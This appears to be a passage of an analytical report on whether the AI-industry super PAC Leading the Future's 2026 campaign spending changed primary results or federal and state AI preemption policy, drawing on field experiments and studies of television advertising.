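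A super PAC can keep unspent money for the next election, as Fairshake did after 2024. Leading the Future has about a tenth of what Fairshake still had at the end of 2025.

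## Whether the advertising changed votes or policy

Leading the Future supported 35 candidates in the 2026 primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. That record is weak evidence that the advertising changed votes, because the network mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway.

### What a win rate measures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group supports twenty candidates who each have an 85% chance of winning, and its advertising does nothing. On average, 17 will win, and the group can announce an 85% success rate. If the advertising instead raised each candidate's chance to 90%, the average would be 18 wins. Luck alone would often move the total by one or two, so nobody could tell from the number of wins whether the advertising had worked.

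Leading the Future's record was better than the one in the illustration, but that doesn't show its advertising worked without a good estimate of its candidates' chances beforehand. If each of the 35 had an 85% chance of winning, about 30 would be expected to win, and there would be only a 2% chance of 34 or more winning. At 95% each, the expected number rises to about 33, and the chance of 34 or more to nearly half. Both calculations treat the races as independent. Most of the 35 were incumbents or had Trump's endorsement, so 95% is probably closer. A proper test would need each candidate's odds just before the network's first payment.

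Counting every race equally can also hide where the money went. Fairshake's claimed success rate in 2026 was about 92%, but White found that about half of the $154.5 million it spent had backed losing candidates. Weighting races by spending does not hurt Leading the Future's primary record, since only about 5% of its money went to a losing candidate if Alex Bores's defeat counts as a success. But when a candidate was sure to win, weighting the race by spending gives no better evidence that the advertising mattered.

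White's separation of favorites from competitive races is more useful. In the competitive ones, Fairshake's side did little better than a coin toss would.

### What experiments have found

The most reliable way to measure the effect of campaigning is to choose at random which voters receive it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field studies, most of them randomized, with nine new ones. Real campaigns used mail, phone calls, home visits or ads to reach some voters and not others, and researchers compared how the two groups voted. The new studies covered home visits in 2015 and 2016 by Working America, a national canvassing group.

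In general elections, campaign contact during the last two months changed candidates' support by an estimated average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter persuaded in 800. Earlier contact sometimes worked, but the effect faded. In one television experiment, advertisements raised a candidate's support by more than five points when researchers measured it immediately, but later there was no effect they could detect.

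Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters close to a general election already know each candidate's party and have heard most of what they want to remember. They expected campaigning to work better in primaries, where voters don't choose between parties. Their seven estimates from primaries average 4.5 points, an effect they call clear and significant, but the confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the effect could be zero.

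The average also depends heavily on small studies with very large results. In one, in-person visits from the candidate appeared to raise support by 42 points, with an interval from 5 to 80. The two most precise studies found much smaller effects, 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for recorded phone calls. The evidence from ballot measures, which also lack party labels, is firmer, with an average effect of 3.2 points and an interval from 1.4 to 5.0.

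These results make it plausible that outside money can matter in a House primary, but they do not show that Laurie Buckhout needed it to win. Asa Buck would have beaten her if 2.5% of the voters had switched from her to him. That share is larger than the effect of the mail in the precise study and smaller than the average of all seven estimates. None of the seven estimates is for television advertising. Where possible, they measure the effect on people the campaign reached, and American Mission cannot have reached everyone who voted in northeastern North Carolina.

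### What television advertising does

Studies of election results offer much more evidence about television, though they did not assign advertising at random. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examined more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including 3,859 for the House. It measured how many more broadcast advertisements aired in each county for one party than for the other in the last two months before the election, including those bought by outside groups.

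Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which makes the effect of the advertising hard to isolate. Sides and colleagues therefore compared each county with itself across elections, after allowing for whatever affected the whole state or district that year. They also compared neighboring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets, because people on either side of such a border are usually similar but see different advertisements.

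| Office | Gain in vote share from airing 100 more advertisements than the other side |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 points |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

The effect of advertising is larger for offices that voters know less about. In surveys, 47% of people could not say how liberal or conservative House candidates were, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. The advertising seems to have worked by changing opinions, since the comparison of neighboring counties found no effect on which party's supporters turned out.

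These small effects are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's average of about zero, because their confidence interval is wide enough to include them.

The House figures apply fairly well to Buckhout's defeat in November. She needed about 1.7 points more of the two-party vote to catch Don Davis, which at these rates would have taken roughly 2,000 additional airings unanswered by his side. The average county in the data had about 450 airings for the Democratic House candidate and 375 for the Republican. Leading the Future's decision to stay out of the race in the fall was therefore probably not the reason she lost. Its February advertising can't have helped her much in November, except by helping her win the nomination, because Sides and colleagues found that even advertisements from the summer had no effect on the results.

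The study is less useful for her primary because it excludes primary advertising. The pattern in the table suggests that effects should be larger when voters know little about the candidates and can't choose by party. But the estimates come from contests between two sides. In a field of five, an advertisement for Buckhout might take votes from any of her four opponents, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce Buck's total.

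*Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) studies contests that also lack party labels. But presidential candidates appear in national debates and get months of news coverage, so their voters have far more information than voters in a House primary. An estimate of advertising's effect in a presidential primary could easily be too low for a House primary.

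### How someone could measure it

The AI groups' political spending had no randomly chosen comparison group, the main feature of an experiment. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, was using the word in a looser sense when she told NPR that the spending was "a real experiment" in whether money could sway these races (Michigan Public).

Leading the Future could have created a comparison group cheaply. A sender of mail or text messages can leave a random tenth of the names off its list and survey both groups after the election. A television buyer can choose at random which areas see the advertisements first. The network does not appear to have published any test of this kind. Campaigns do run such tests, and Kalla and Broockman conducted all nine of their new studies in partnership with Working America.

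Without the network's help, researchers would need to know when and where each advertisement ran and how each precinct voted. They could then compare neighboring precincts in different television markets, as Sides and colleagues did with counties. American Mission's FEC filing on Buckhout does not show when and where each advertisement ran. Even with a full broadcast schedule, researchers could not separate the effect of the network's advertising from that of Buckhout's own if both ran in the same places. They would need to combine data from many primaries, preferably including some where the network spent money and the candidate did not.

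### Fear, access and "kindred spirits"

Advertising could also affect policy without swaying any voters, if politicians believe it works. In The Texas Tribune, Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that policymakers "across the board" would probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and expects to do so again, and that they "may be afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the groups were supporting candidates who already agreed with them, not trying to convert anyone.

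If Vandewalker is right, some legislators who never received help from the network will become more cautious about regulating AI. If Roberts is right, members will vote as they would have anyway, and the money matters only where it changes who holds a seat. About 70% of Leading the Future's primary spending supported candidates, which fits Roberts's account. The $8.2 million campaign against Bores fits Vandewalker's, since the likely winners of that race mostly agreed with Bores about AI.

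Roberts also pointed out that new members have little power and that much would depend on which party won the House and which committees the network's allies joined. Democrats won, so most of the Republican newcomers the network supported will start in the minority. Nine of the Democrats it backed in the later primaries were incumbents. The spending on them attracted little attention and probably changed few results, but it may prove to be the network's most useful, because returning members in the majority can do more for a donor than new members in the minority.

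Cryptocurrency is the best precedent for influence through fear or reward. CNBC credits Fairshake's 2024 campaign with the passage of a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. But Trump also wanted that bill, and most voters ignored the subject. AI legislation affects jobs, children and electricity bills, so a member of Congress who gives the industry what it wants is more likely to face complaints from voters.

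Clear cases of politicians changing position on AI under pressure from the network are hard to find. Governor Kathy Hochul got New York's legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties in the RAISE Act. By then Leading the Future had named Bores as a target, but it had hardly begun spending. The changes also brought the law closer to California's, which could have been her only reason for wanting them.

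Colorado made a larger retreat. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill replacing the state's 2024 AI law with one that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The visible pressure on Colorado came from undecided lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

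The Trump administration moved the other way. Its officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced in April that its new Mythos model had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that concern about Mythos and another Anthropic model had also led to more bills in Congress. Anthropic funds his network, but the timing supports his claim. Mythos seems to have changed the debate more than either network's advertisements, few of which mentioned AI.

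These cases would not reveal a legislator who quietly decided against introducing a bill. Votes might show whether the advertising influenced legislators, but the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium a month before Leading the Future was founded, and neither chamber seems to have held a comparable vote since.

### Preemption in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override many state laws. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". House Republican leaders needed little persuading, and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, later told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so any bill would also need Democratic votes. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued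 that a bill would need Democratic support even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required developers of the most advanced models to prepare risk plans before release, and it would have protected whistleblowers (eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of such models, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

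The Federal Trade Commission pursued preemption without Congress. On July 1 it asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to be open about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. The federal government could also order restrictions on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026).

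LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. That would defeat much of the purpose of preemption for a company that wants one set of rules, since California or New York could still demand more.

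By the start of December, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

Leading the Future supported two of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors. It announced its support for Obernolte in the second half of May, less than three weeks before he and Trahan published their draft. It had also endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, that spring. The network is more likely to have supported both men because of views they already held, as Roberts would expect, than to have bought the bill. Legislation this broad usually takes much longer than three weeks to negotiate.

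Fear of the network explains Trahan's conduct less well. She moved toward preemption in June, but in late summer she endorsed Tram Nguyen over Dan Koh, whom the network was supporting in Massachusetts. In November she moved away from the kind of preemption the network wanted. The election result explains that change better than the advertising does, since her party no longer needed to offer Republicans as much.

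Few of the newcomers the network helped elect could have affected any of this, because most will not take their seats until January 2027. The proposals also left more power to the states as the year went on, while the network's spending grew, though they might have left the states still more without the money. The effects of campaign spending are also hard to separate from those of lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to figures from the watchdog group Issue One reported by NPR. That is nearly twice what Leading the Future spent on all the 2026 primaries. Lobbyists can also ask for changes to particular clauses of a bill, which could not be done through an advertisement about a candidate's background, such as the one about Buckhout's military service.
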